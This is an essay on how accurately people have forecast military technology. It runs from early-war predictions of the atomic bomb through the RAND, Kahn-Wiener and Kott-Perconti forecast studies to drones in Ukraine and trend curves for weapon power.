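Niels Bohr accepted the physics of a bomb but doubted that one could practically be built. He had worked out that slow neutrons split mainly uranium-235, a lighter form that makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. It is chemically almost identical to the rest, so a factory has to separate it using a tiny difference in weight. On 16 April 1939 he told colleagues at Princeton that making a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". In another version of the remark, which Ord quotes, the United States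 would have to become "one huge factory".

Bohr was right that separating uranium-235 would be the main obstacle, and it took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. But he overestimated the effort required, although he joked when he saw the factories that he had been right. At its peak in 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, roughly one American worker in 500, and used 0.4% of national income. The whole programme cost about as much as nine days of American war spending.

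In August 1939, Winston Churchill wrote to Kingsley Wood, the air minister, at Frederick Lindemann's urging. Churchill worried that Germany might bluff Britain with talk of a secret uranium weapon. He told Wood that extracting the active part of the uranium would take many years, and that a large mass would blow itself apart with "a mild detonation" before it could produce a more violent explosion. Ruane (2022) quotes a gloomier line from the same letter: humanity was "crawling nearer to the point when it will be able to destroy itself completely".

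Churchill's advice was sound for an air minister in 1939, since nobody had a bomb for another six years, but he was wrong that uranium was unlikely to be much more dangerous than ordinary explosives. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, usually disagreed with Churchill's adviser Frederick Lindemann, yet he also thought that nobody could make a bomb. Newspapers overestimated the danger. In May 1939 a *New York Times* writer claimed that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles across.

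Badash and colleagues find that most physicists who thought a bomb was possible expected the next generation to build it. As a result, few of them gave much thought in 1939 to what a bomb would mean.

### From tons to a pound

Most of these judgements depended on the size of the critical mass. The cost of a bomb was roughly the critical mass multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram, and in 1939 nobody knew either number. The critical mass also determined whether an aircraft could carry the bomb and how many bombs a country could make. If a bomb needed tons of uranium-235, Bohr was right that nobody could afford one, but a large industrial country could afford one that needed a few kilograms.

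In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons for the critical mass of uranium, or 13 tons if a surrounding shell reflected escaping neutrons back in. Ord describes this as a figure for uranium-235, but it fits natural uranium better. Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that people at the time imagined a bomb as tons of natural uranium. No amount of natural uranium would have made a bomb. The idea of a huge weapon persisted that August, when Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a bomb could destroy a whole port but might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to arrive by boat.

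Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee at the University of Birmingham, had worked out a general formula for the critical mass but published it without putting in any numbers. Frisch had also moved to Birmingham, and in about February 1940 he asked Peierls what would happen with a lump of pure uranium-235. They guessed the inputs and got a critical mass of about 600 grams, as Reed (2025) explains in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. The modern value is about 46 kilograms, more than 70 times as large. Their estimate was too low because they overestimated how readily uranium-235 splits when neutrons hit it.

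In less than a year, estimates of the material needed had fallen by a factor of about 70,000, from 44 tons to little more than a pound. Nobody had yet isolated even a gram of uranium-235. The new figure was badly wrong, but it correctly implied that a bomb would be expensive rather than impossible.

Frisch and Peierls also saw that the reaction had to be fast, because nearly all the energy comes at the end. Splitting a kilogram of uranium takes about 80 doublings. After 70, only about a gram has split, releasing as much energy as 20 tons of TNT. Ten more doublings bring the total to nearly 20,000 tons, so if the uranium heats up and flies apart ten doublings too soon, the explosion is a thousand times weaker. Fast neutrons can finish the reaction in time, but slow neutrons take too long, and a bomb that relied on them would have fizzled much as Churchill predicted in his letter. The American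 programme overlooked this for two years, until the British explained it.

In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), written for the British government, the two men predicted an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, which would probably destroy the centre of a big city. They warned that wind would spread radioactive material and kill civilians, which might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use. They thought the only effective reply to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with another. They said they were not competent to discuss strategy, but their view of deterrence was a better forecast of the nuclear age than any general had made.

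### The MAUD report

The memorandum led the government to set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to investigate the bomb. Frisch and Peierls could not join because they were foreigners, but they served as consultants. Its members wrote in their 1941 report, reproduced in the Nuclear Museum's *MAUD report*, that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief" but had concluded that an effective uranium bomb was possible.

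Ord compares the committee's main estimates with the American results, and the International Churchill Society (2013) gives its forecast of the date.

| | MAUD report, July 1941 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in each bomb | 10 kg | About 51 kg |
| Energy released, in TNT | 3,600 tons | About 13,000 tons at Hiroshima |
| Cost of the plant | $20 million | At least $870 million |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | About $97 million |
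| First bomb ready | End of 1943 | Summer of 1945 |

The committee did well on the physics. It expected each kilogram of uranium-235 to release as much energy as 360 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 255 tons per kilogram. To estimate the damage, it used calculations by the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had found that only part of the energy would go into the blast because much of it would heat the air. The Churchill Archives Centre's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb* notes that Taylor also expected the blast to do more damage to buildings than that of an ordinary explosive because it would last longer.

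The committee's forecasts of cost and time were much worse, because no one had built a plant of this kind before. But its optimism may have helped the project survive. Badash and colleagues suggest that history might have been different if anyone had predicted the final cost of $2 billion when Roosevelt first agreed to support research in 1939. The MAUD report was one of the most useful forecasts of the century for decision makers.

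Lindemann had changed his mind by August 1941, when he summarised the report for Churchill, by then prime minister. Churchill wrote that he was personally "quite content with the existing explosives", but approved a British project.

In Washington, Lyman Briggs, the head of the government's uranium committee, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He persuaded several leading scientists that a bomb was feasible, and Vannevar Bush, who directed America's wartime research, then took over and expanded the programme. The United States had spent about $15 million by the autumn of 1942, and spent more than a hundred times as much over the next three years.

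Late in 1942 Bush predicted that the bomb would cost $400 million and that production would start around the beginning of 1945. It cost five times that much, but the first bomb was only about six months late. The historian Alex Wellerstein said in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the date was partly a lucky guess, since the project did not go as Bush had planned.

### Germany, Leahy and Farm Hall

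When war broke out in September 1939, Germany was the only great power with a military office working solely on fission. Its scientists hoped to use graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor, but they wrongly measured it as unsuitable, perhaps because their samples were impure. They turned instead to heavy water, a rare form of water that they never had enough of. They also arranged the uranium in their experimental reactors inefficiently until February 1945.

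The German physicists' estimates for a bomb were better than their reactors suggest. Early in 1942, a German army report estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235, a range that includes the modern figure. That June, a field marshal asked how large a bomb would have to be to destroy a city, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg reportedly said about the size of a pineapple. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later recalled Heisenberg saying that developing the means of production would take at least two years, even with full support. That autumn the physicists gave Speer an estimate of three or four years, and he gave up on the bomb.

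The German estimate of the time needed was reasonable. The Americans took another three years, even with far more money and factories that were not being bombed. The Germans' worst error was to assume that if they could not build the weapon during the war, nobody could. Allied scientists made the opposite error and believed the German effort was a close rival to their own.

Some of the last doubters were on the Allied side. Admiral Leahy told President Truman in the spring of 1945 that the bomb would never go off. By then the project had spent most of its money. Even the physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, were unsure what would happen. Before the first test, on 16 July, they bet a dollar each on the size of the explosion, with guesses from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, guessed 300 tons. The result was about 20,000 tons. Rabi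 won with a guess of 18,000, reportedly because he arrived late and the lower numbers were taken.

Ten captured German scientists heard about Hiroshima on the evening of 6 August at Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence had hidden microphones. Heisenberg said, "I don't believe a word of the whole thing." He suspected that someone in America had given an ordinary explosive an impressive name. Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, told the others that they were all second-raters if the Americans had a uranium bomb.

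A fuller news broadcast later that evening convinced them. As Heisenberg tried to explain how the bomb worked, he spoke of tons of uranium-235. Hahn asked why he had previously said 50 kilograms. Heisenberg had reasoned that the neutrons descended from a single fission must stay inside the metal through all 80 doublings, which would require a huge lump. But many neutrons can escape, as long as each fission still causes more than one other on average. Within days he worked out a much smaller figure and explained it to his colleagues in a lecture.

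Historians still argue about these recordings. Some think Heisenberg never understood the bomb, while others think he never tried hard to do the calculations because he saw no chance of building one. His exchange with Hahn fits the second view slightly better, since he had once given nearly the right number. Either way, his disbelief seems genuine. He probably knew more about the bomb than anyone else in Germany, yet he had no idea that the Americans had built one.

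### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In 1939 Szilard, who had thought of the chain reaction more than five years earlier, tried to keep research on it from Germany. On 2 February he wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris about holding back publication, and promised to cable if American physicists agreed on a plan. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later without mentioning secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed the plan had been dropped, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

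Szilard's group kept pressing for secrecy. The Columbia physicists delayed their own papers, and leading British scientists promised to help. On 31 March a colleague of Szilard's cabled Paris to ask the French to delay theirs too. According to Weart, the French refused because they believed in open science, feared that rivals would publish first, and had concluded from a muddled American press release that the secret was already out. They also thought a bomb was many years away, because they assumed it would need tons of natural uranium.

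On 22 April the French reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. Within days, scientists in Britain and Germany had written to their governments, and both countries began official research.

The campaign did better in 1940. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to hold back one that pointed the way to plutonium, the new element in the Nagasaki bomb. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep quiet about how well graphite worked, but the head of the Columbia department took Szilard's side. Weart thinks that publishing the graphite result might conceivably have corrected the German mistake and changed the course of the war. That is possible, but Soviet physicists published a correct result for graphite the same year in a leading American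 journal, and Ord finds that the countries it would have helped apparently failed to notice. A paper by Fermi would presumably have attracted more attention.

The researcher Katja Grace examined whether Szilard's foresight had made the world safer, and MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusions. She credits him with several correct predictions and thinks his efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat. But this may have mattered little, because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. The letter to Roosevelt led to the committee under Briggs, which does not seem to have caused the later expansion of the American programme. Wellerstein told Grace that the bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time without the letter. He thinks Szilard's most lasting influence was the habit of secrecy, which physicists began voluntarily and the army later took over.

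Being right early gave Szilard little power over events. He could get people he knew to delay their papers, but he could not stop a laboratory in Paris from publishing or get the US government to move faster.

### Less than seven years

The bomb was used in war six years and eight months after fission was discovered, about a third of the time an ordinary major weapons programme takes. The useful warning time was even shorter, because most experts were doubtful for at least the first two years. The MAUD committee made the first well-founded official forecast in July 1941, four years before Hiroshima, and the United States did not commit itself fully until September 1942.

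Governments outside the Allied project had even less to go on. In 1939 newspapers were writing about uranium bombs, but by mid-1940 American physicists were withholding important results. Soviet scientists guessed the reason when well-known names vanished from the journals, and Soviet spies soon confirmed it. Japan had about 100 researchers on the problem. In March 1943 a group of physicists advising its navy concluded that an atomic bomb was possible, but that probably not even the United States could build one during the war.

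## How accurate have organised forecasts of military technology been since 1937?

The forecasts of the atomic bomb came from individual physicists or from committees that studied a single weapon. Governments and research institutes have also organised broader forecasts, in which a group publishes a list of what it expects across many technologies. Other researchers have checked such lists decades later. The share of forecasts they judged to have come true varies from 14% to 76%, partly because they counted in different ways.

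### The 1937 report

William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, directed *Technological trends and national policy, including the social implications of new inventions* (Ogburn, 1937) for the National Resources Committee, a federal planning body. He wanted the government to see the social effects of inventions early enough to prepare for them. He argued that highways were too narrow because nobody had planned for the car. According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, the report ran to 450,000 words, and President Roosevelt took it with him on a weekend cruise down the Potomac in the summer of 1937.

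A newspaper summary, *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, lists thirteen inventions that the committee wanted planners to study at once: the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, artificial fibres made from cellulose, synthetic rubber, prefabricated houses, television, facsimile transmission, the car trailer, petrol made from coal, aircraft that could climb steeply, and "tray agriculture" (growing crops without soil).

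At least nine of the thirteen became important, if we count the helicopter as a steeply climbing aircraft. That is a good hit rate, though most of them already worked in some form in 1937. The committee also did well to ask whether the cotton picker would send the South's surplus labour into northern and western cities. Over the next three decades millions of black Americans did move there, although wartime jobs and segregation were also causes.

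Later writers often say that the report missed nuclear energy, radar, jet engines and antibiotics. None of the four is among the thirteen inventions. Some chapters may still mention them, but a passing mention in 450,000 words would have been of little use to a planner.

The committee could hardly have avoided some of these omissions. Nobody knew about fission until the end of 1938. British and American teams were developing radar in secret. The British engineer Frank Whittle first ran a jet engine in April 1937, just before the report came out. Leaving out penicillin is harder to excuse, since Alexander Fleming had described it in print in 1929, but nobody had yet purified it or cured a patient's infection by injecting it. Ogburn's report was also about civilian life, so it would be unfair to count it as a failed forecast of weapons.

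The committee's estimate of how long inventions take was more misleading than its list. The committee looked at nineteen very useful inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913. On average, 24 years passed between the first working model or patent and the first practical use, another 14 before commercial success, and another 12 before the invention became important. Planners could therefore expect about fifty years' warning. The same averages, counted from Szilard's 1934 patent, put the first practical use of a nuclear chain reaction in 1958 and its important use in 1984.

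Other American forecasts of the time were less successful. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared fifty years of predictions with the outcomes and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

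### Vannevar Bush and the long-range missile

Vannevar Bush forecast the date of the atomic bomb to within about six months, but his forecast for long-range missiles was worse. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a chosen city was impossible and would remain so for many years, adding, "I think we can leave that out of our thinking."

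Bush was reasoning from the rockets he knew. The German V-2 carried about a tonne roughly 200 miles and often missed by several miles. The Nagasaki bomb weighed more than four tonnes and destroyed most buildings only within about a mile. An intercontinental missile carrying such a bomb therefore needed a far bigger rocket and much better aim.

The hydrogen bomb made accuracy less important. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the energy released. A one-megaton warhead has fifty times the energy of the Nagasaki bomb, so it does the same damage about 3.7 times as far away. In 1954, when lighter hydrogen bombs were expected, advisers to the US Air Force recommended relaxing the accuracy required of a long-range missile from 1,500 feet to two or three nautical miles. The Soviet Union successfully flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957.

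A major weapon takes more than a decade to develop, so a government that left the missile out of its thinking in 1945 risked starting too late, even if twelve years counts as "many years", as Bush could argue. Other experts disagreed with him at the time. Scientific advisers to the army air forces were already considering a rocket with a range of 6,000 miles.

### RAND asks 82 experts

By the 1960s the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, was advising on decisions whose effects would last for decades, but its staff had almost no tested method of forecasting that far ahead. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) tried a method called the Delphi technique.

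Delphi replaces the committee meeting with a series of questionnaires that people answer separately. In a meeting, they may defer to the most persuasive speaker or refuse to abandon an opinion they have stated in public. Once the answers are in, the organisers send everyone a summary, with reasons for the unusual answers, and ask whether anyone wants to change an estimate. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. They divided the participants into six panels, on subjects such as space, automation and weapons, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart.

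The experts estimated when each development would have an even chance of having happened. Their middle estimate for the widespread and socially accepted use of drugs to change people's personalities moved from 2050 in the first round of dates to 2000 in the next and 1983 in the last. The spread of opinion also narrowed. Part of the change came from clearer wording, as Gordon and Helmer admitted, and a few people had joined or left the panel. Agreement among experts is weak evidence of accuracy if their shared estimate can move by 67 years in a few months.

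The weapons panel suggested 58 developments. The organisers dropped 26 because most of the panel thought they were unlikely to work or would have little effect. The remaining 32 ranged from small nuclear weapons for ground troops, which the US Army already had, to mind reading, which came last. Dolphins for finding submarines came third from last. The US Navy was already studying dolphins, and by 1971 it was using them to guard a harbour in Vietnam, though against swimmers rather than submarines.

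Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' answers into short descriptions of the years 1984 and 2000. Some of the military forecasts are specific enough to compare with what happened. Mullins (2018) also assessed several of them in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker.

| Forecast made in 1964 | Due by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
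| Much better ways of hunting submarines | 1984 | Right: Mullins dates this to 1980 |
| Deep-diving submarines that are hard to detect | 1984 | Largely right: a Soviet titanium submarine dived below 1,000 metres in 1984 |
| Effective ground-launched defence against intercontinental missiles | 1984 | Wrong: the United States closed its only site in 1976 |
| Various directed-energy weapons, such as lasers | 1984 | Mostly wrong: British warships carried lasers to dazzle pilots in 1982, but the US Navy first deployed a more destructive one in 2014 |
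| Effective air-launched defence against intercontinental missiles | 2000 | Wrong |
| Weather manipulation for military purposes | 2000 | Wrong according to Mullins, but debatable |

Mullins's researchers marked the military forecast about changing the weather as unrealised because nobody had conclusively shown that people can do it. That verdict is debatable because the United States seeded clouds over enemy supply routes in South-East Asia from 1967 to 1972, hoping that heavier rain would wash out the roads. It is unclear whether this worked. But the researchers marked a civilian forecast of regional weather control as fully realised because programmes existed, whether or not they worked.

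About one in six of the RAND forecasts came true close to the expected date. Mullins counts 11 successes out of 61 in one place but gives a percentage that fits 10. Nearly two-thirds of the forecasts had not come true by the time of the check. Those that had usually came true early, by an average of about six years. That average is slightly misleading, because a forecast that comes true in 2040 will be very late but could not be counted at the time of the check.

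The list of 32 does not clearly include three of the most important new military technologies of the following decades: the laser-guided bomb, which American aircraft first used in 1968, the stealth aircraft, which entered service in 1983, and the satellite-guided bomb, first used in 1999. The nearest match is an item about lasers that mentions their use as "illuminators", which is roughly how a laser-guided bomb finds its target. Some of the 26 ideas that the panel voted out may have been closer.

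Gordon and Helmer did not expect anything better, writing that such a study "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs". They tried to get round this by asking the science panel which inventions the world urgently needed, on the principle that necessity is the mother of invention. That might have helped with something like radar, which air forces badly wanted, but it would not have helped with fission, which Hahn and Strassmann discovered without looking for it.

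### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had left RAND to found the Hudson Institute, published a more famous list with Anthony Wiener. *The Year 2000* named a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century.

*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) checked the list. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the method. Eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable success to "What?" for a forecast that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade.

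About 45 of the hundred forecasts passed. Albright sorted them into nine fields, including defence. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the general use of computers in business. The four worst included two kinds of human hibernation and "inexpensive and reasonably effective" ground-based missile defence. RAND's experts had also expected this kind of missile defence too soon.

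Albright's explanation is that computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. A forecaster could do well by extending those trends, without foreseeing any particular invention, but there was no comparable trend to extend for hibernation.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations by 2000, about twice as many as arrived. The wording is loose enough that they may have expected fewer, but they called a second list of 25 possibilities less likely, and some of those had odds as good as five to one in favour. This suggests they gave the first hundred even better odds.

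A score of 45% is hard to interpret, as Muehlhauser says, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts to judge the same hundred items. Some may have looked obvious at the time. Getting 45 difficult predictions right is a better result than getting 80 easy ones right, but the percentages don't account for difficulty.

### Do forecasts get worse as they look further ahead?

In 2011 analysts at the Tauri Group, an American consultancy, scored 300 technology forecasts for the Pentagon's research office. Fye and colleagues published the results in 2013, and Kott and Perconti summarise them. Between 38% and 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did.

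Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's time span. This gave longer forecasts a wider margin, which makes the fall to 14% more striking.

Mullins, who had worked on the earlier study, used the same rule in 2018 and found no fall in accuracy at longer ranges. Her team took 761 long-range forecasts from sixteen documents about technology, population, economics and other subjects, and could establish what had happened for 435 of them. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty years and 37% beyond that. For technology alone it was 37%. The two studies used different documents, and Fye and colleagues had excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers. The 14% figure therefore comes from one collection of forecasts and is a poor basis for a general rule about how fast accuracy declines.

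Accuracy depended more on the forecasting method than on how far ahead the forecast reached. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 17% for those based on expert opinion, nearly all of which came from the RAND study.

Mullins's figures do not support her conclusion that every method did better than an uninformed guess. She calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, a higher rate than the experts achieved. Her test could not rule out that the experts did at least as well as chance, and she treated this as evidence that they did better. There were too few forecasts for the test to show whether they did better or worse. The 21% is also debatable, because the calculation assumes that every predicted event eventually happens, and many never do.

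### From 14% to 76%

Kott and Perconti found a much higher score for the 81 statements they studied about the military technology of 2020. The statements came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a US Army project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a novel by the army intelligence officer Ralph Peters. O'Hanlon contributed to 33 statements, more than anyone else. Ten army scientists judged the statements, making 637 assessments in total and at least four for each statement. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view instead of taking a simple average, and gave more weight to those who knew the subject best.

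The mean score was 0.76 out of 1. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information did best.

| Subject of the forecast | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Sensors and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight | 0.50 |

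The 38 statements in the first three rows averaged 0.87, and the 43 in the other four averaged 0.65. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Kott and Perconti say the reasons are far from obvious. Albright's steady trends are a plausible explanation, but Kott has elsewhere fitted a smooth long-run curve to weapon performance too.

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from how the studies scored forecasts, most clearly in how they treated timing. Suppose someone in 1996 predicted a robot scout for 2020. Fye's rule allows a 24-year forecast an error of about seven years, so the robot could appear anywhere from roughly 2013 to 2027. If it appeared in 2005, the forecast would fail under Fye's rule because the robot came too early. Kott and Perconti would count the same forecast as entirely true, because they asked only whether the technology existed by 2020.

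Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis, 152 (36%) came true within the permitted time, and 236 (56%) came true at some point. Replacing the time window with a simple deadline would therefore raise the score for her collection by at most twenty percentage points, since some of those that missed the window were late and would have failed Kott and Perconti's test as well.

Allowing partial credit hardly changes the accuracy rate. The assessors could call a statement half true, but 71 of the 81 final scores were either 0 or 1. If we count a statement as correct only when it scored above one half, 73% were correct.

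Kott and Perconti's choice of statements probably accounts for more of the gap. Nearly half of the statements were about information technology, and some of the others were easy to get right. One was that "a tank munition will be laser-guided", but Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles in the 1980s. Kott and Perconti shortened and reworded the predictions they found, so O'Hanlon may have meant something more advanced. Other statements nearly contradict each other. O'Hanlon predicted that no ground vehicle or aircraft would carry laser weapons, while two other sources predicted an airborne laser that could shoot down aircraft. The list has a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. When a list includes both sides of a disagreement, about half of those statements will usually turn out to be right whatever happens.

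Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats. When a source said that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they recorded that it would be available by then. This could raise or lower the score, because they gave a cautious forecast the same credit or blame as a confident one.

The assessment's independence is also open to question, because Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, Perconti was its director, and all ten assessors worked for the army. They knew the subject well, but they were judging predictions that their own organisation had spent twenty years trying to fulfil. If the army funded robot scouts after reading a forecast of them, for example, it helped make that forecast accurate. This may not matter to a research manager, since the forecast still identified something the army could build, but it matters more to anyone who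 wants to know whether the same methods would reveal what an enemy is building.

### What the scores leave out

Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval and air technology, and subjects too secret to check from public sources. This was sensible, since their assessors were experts in land warfare, but it removed the weapons most likely to include a black ball. We can infer very little from a score of 0.76 for tank shells and battlefield sensors about how well anyone would foresee a new pathogen.

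They also did not count false negatives. They call this "a far more profound limitation" than the vagueness of the statements, and say that failing to forecast a technology is just as serious as forecasting one that never arrives. In war, failing to forecast a weapon may well be worse, because a country can lose the war to a weapon it didn't expect, while a false alarm wastes part of a research budget.

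Other reviews make the same choice. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), examines failed predictions and explicitly leaves out events that forecasters missed, such as the Arab Spring.

Kott and Perconti returned to their results in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), a paper for the NATO Defense College. Its summary gives the accuracy as "76% or better" and recommends long-term forecasting as a guide to NATO's research decisions. The summary does not mention the technologies that forecasters missed, an important omission for anyone deciding how far to rely on the number. In July 2026 the college published another paper, *Betting on blue*, on how NATO could improve its forecasting for acquisitions. Better forecasts would help there, but buyers mostly choose among equipment that somebody has already proposed.

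### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested some of these forecasts. Three of Kott and Perconti's five sources had predicted in the 1990s that swarms of armed drones could destroy many ground targets. They were right about the idea of the weapon more than twenty years in advance. In 2018, O'Hanlon made a new set of forecasts for 2020 to 2040 and listed robotics among the fields where he expected revolutionary change.

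The drone's price and numbers were harder to foresee. Many of the drones that Ukraine and Russia use are small, cost a few hundred dollars, and consist largely of parts developed for hobbyists and consumer electronics. Each side has used millions of them. In 2025 a senior member of Ukraine's parliament estimated that drones were causing about 70% of casualties on both sides. Soldiers near the front could hardly move in the open without risking attack. This revived the deadly zone that officers had worried about in 1900, on a much larger scale.

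Forecasters may be especially likely to overlook weapons developed from consumer products. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examines the breakthrough technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* selected, many of which sounded more like research disciplines than things a person could buy. It argues that forecasters who expect technology to come from scientific research will tend to overlook new products such as smartphones.

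Kott and Perconti's method would count the forecast of armed drone swarms as a success as soon as one advanced country had a qualified prototype. The forecast would score the same whether an army owned fifty expensive drones or five million cheap ones, even though that difference is what changed the war. Kott and Perconti kept technology separate from politics by leaving out forecasts of how armies would fight, although they thought many of these were remarkably good.

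### A good score and a missing bomb

At least one forecast included the drones used in Ukraine. But a high score can mean little if the forecasts omit the decisive weapon, as the atomic bomb shows. Suppose that in 1920 a panel of officers and engineers had forecast the military technology of 1945. They would probably have predicted faster tanks, longer-range bombers, submarines that could stay at sea longer, bigger aircraft carriers and portable radios, all of which arrived. If they had also predicted a few things that didn't, such as death rays, they might still have scored about 76% while missing the atomic bomb.

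A researcher scoring the panel's list by Kott and Perconti's method would have given it the same score on 5 August 1945 as on 7 August, the day after the bombing of Hiroshima.

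## Why do forecasting methods miss whole classes of weapon?

A panel that set out in 1920 to forecast the weapons of 1945 could have extended past trends in performance, asked the leading experts, or calculated what known physics allowed. Each method has worked well for some weapons. None would have led the panel to predict a workable atomic bomb, but they fail for different reasons, and some of the failures are easier to fix.

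### Seven centuries of firepower

Alexander Kott, whose study with Perconti scored forecasts of army technology, has also plotted a trend in weapons from 1300 to 2015. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) covers weapons that soldiers can move around and fire directly at a target, from bows and muskets to anti-tank guns and tanks. It tracks the kinetic energy (the energy of a moving arrow, ball or shell) that a weapon can send at its target in a given time, divided by the mass of the whole system. This figure doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and has doubled about every 15 years since. At those rates, it rose about 470-fold between 1300 and 1832 and about 4,700-fold between 1832 and 2015. Another thirty years at the later rate would bring a further fourfold rise.

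Besides energy, Kott's formula includes mass, speed, range, crew and rate of fire, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army research uncovers law-like progression of weapons technologies* (2019). These other terms seem to account for much of the growth it measures. We can check this with figures from *Anticipating the Next Technology* (Kott, Perconti and Leslie, 2021). A longbowman in 1180 could send about 565 joules a minute at an enemy, and a soldier with an M27 assault rifle from 2008 can send about 1.2 million. That is 11 doublings in eight centuries, about half as many as Kott's rates imply. The rest presumably come from terms such as range.

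In the same paper, Kott and his colleagues studied 120 infantry weapons and found that the energy of the projectile followed no regular trend. So they looked for a combination of properties that did. They fitted the weights and the growth curve to the data together, and the version they preferred was:

figure of regularity = constant × velocity^2.0 × range^2.35 × rate of fire^0.39 × projectile mass^0.61

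If researchers choose a formula because its values lie close to a smooth curve, the smoothness is weak evidence that weapons obey a law. A better test is whether the formula predicts data it was not fitted to. Kott and colleagues took 1800 and two other dates, and used only weapons from before each date to predict the next century. The average error was 11%. If that refers to the logarithms they plot, the forecast for a modern rifle would be off by a factor of nearly five. This is respectable over a hundred years, but the formula predicts only how well infantry weapons will do a job they already do.

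### Disruptions that keep the curve steady

Kott argues that revolutions in technology keep the curve in this kind of forecast steady. A new kind of weapon typically improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off until another kind overtakes it. Firearms began to overtake bows in the mid-1300s and levelled off between the mid-1600s and the early 1800s. Rifles then improved rapidly. Together, these S-shaped curves form a roughly continuous line, which would flatten out if new kinds of weapon stopped appearing.

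If this is right, a forecaster can usefully predict that something will replace today's rifle without knowing what it will be. But Kott's evidence comes from replacements that did the same job as the old weapon, so they could be plotted on the same chart. The Dupuy Institute's *Data Used for the ARL Paper* (2019) notes that his 195 weapons are all ground-based. Someone using such a curve in 1900 would have correctly predicted more powerful guns, but bombers would not have been on the chart, however well they worked.

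Kott's forecasts for 2050 have the same limitation. Defense One's *This Formula Predicts Soldier Firepower in 2050* (2019) describes soldiers in powered frames carrying machine guns that today need a vehicle or tripod, and 70-ton tanks with guns of up to 155 mm. Both may well appear, but the model's data don't include the small drones that have transformed the war in Ukraine. Kott acknowledges that the model cannot predict advances that would change the trajectory, such as those in directed energy.

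The curve also bends upward in the 1830s, and nothing in the earlier data indicated that it would. A forecaster in 1832 who extended the old rate would have expected about an eightfold rise by 2015 instead of a 4,700-fold one. Kott attributes the bend to the Industrial Revolution, together with the American and French revolutions and other changes. That is plausible, but he could offer this explanation only because he already knew where the bend was.

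### The jump of 1945

Explosives are a much harder test for forecasting methods. Engineers compare them by how much energy a kilogram releases relative to a kilogram of TNT. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by this measure. By 1945 the best was about 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 about 5 million times (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*).

*Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that the earlier rate of progress would have taken about 7,000 years to produce the first jump. This implies that explosives had been doubling in power about once every 600 years, so a forecaster in 1940 who extended the trend would have expected the best explosive of 1945 to be less than 1% more powerful.

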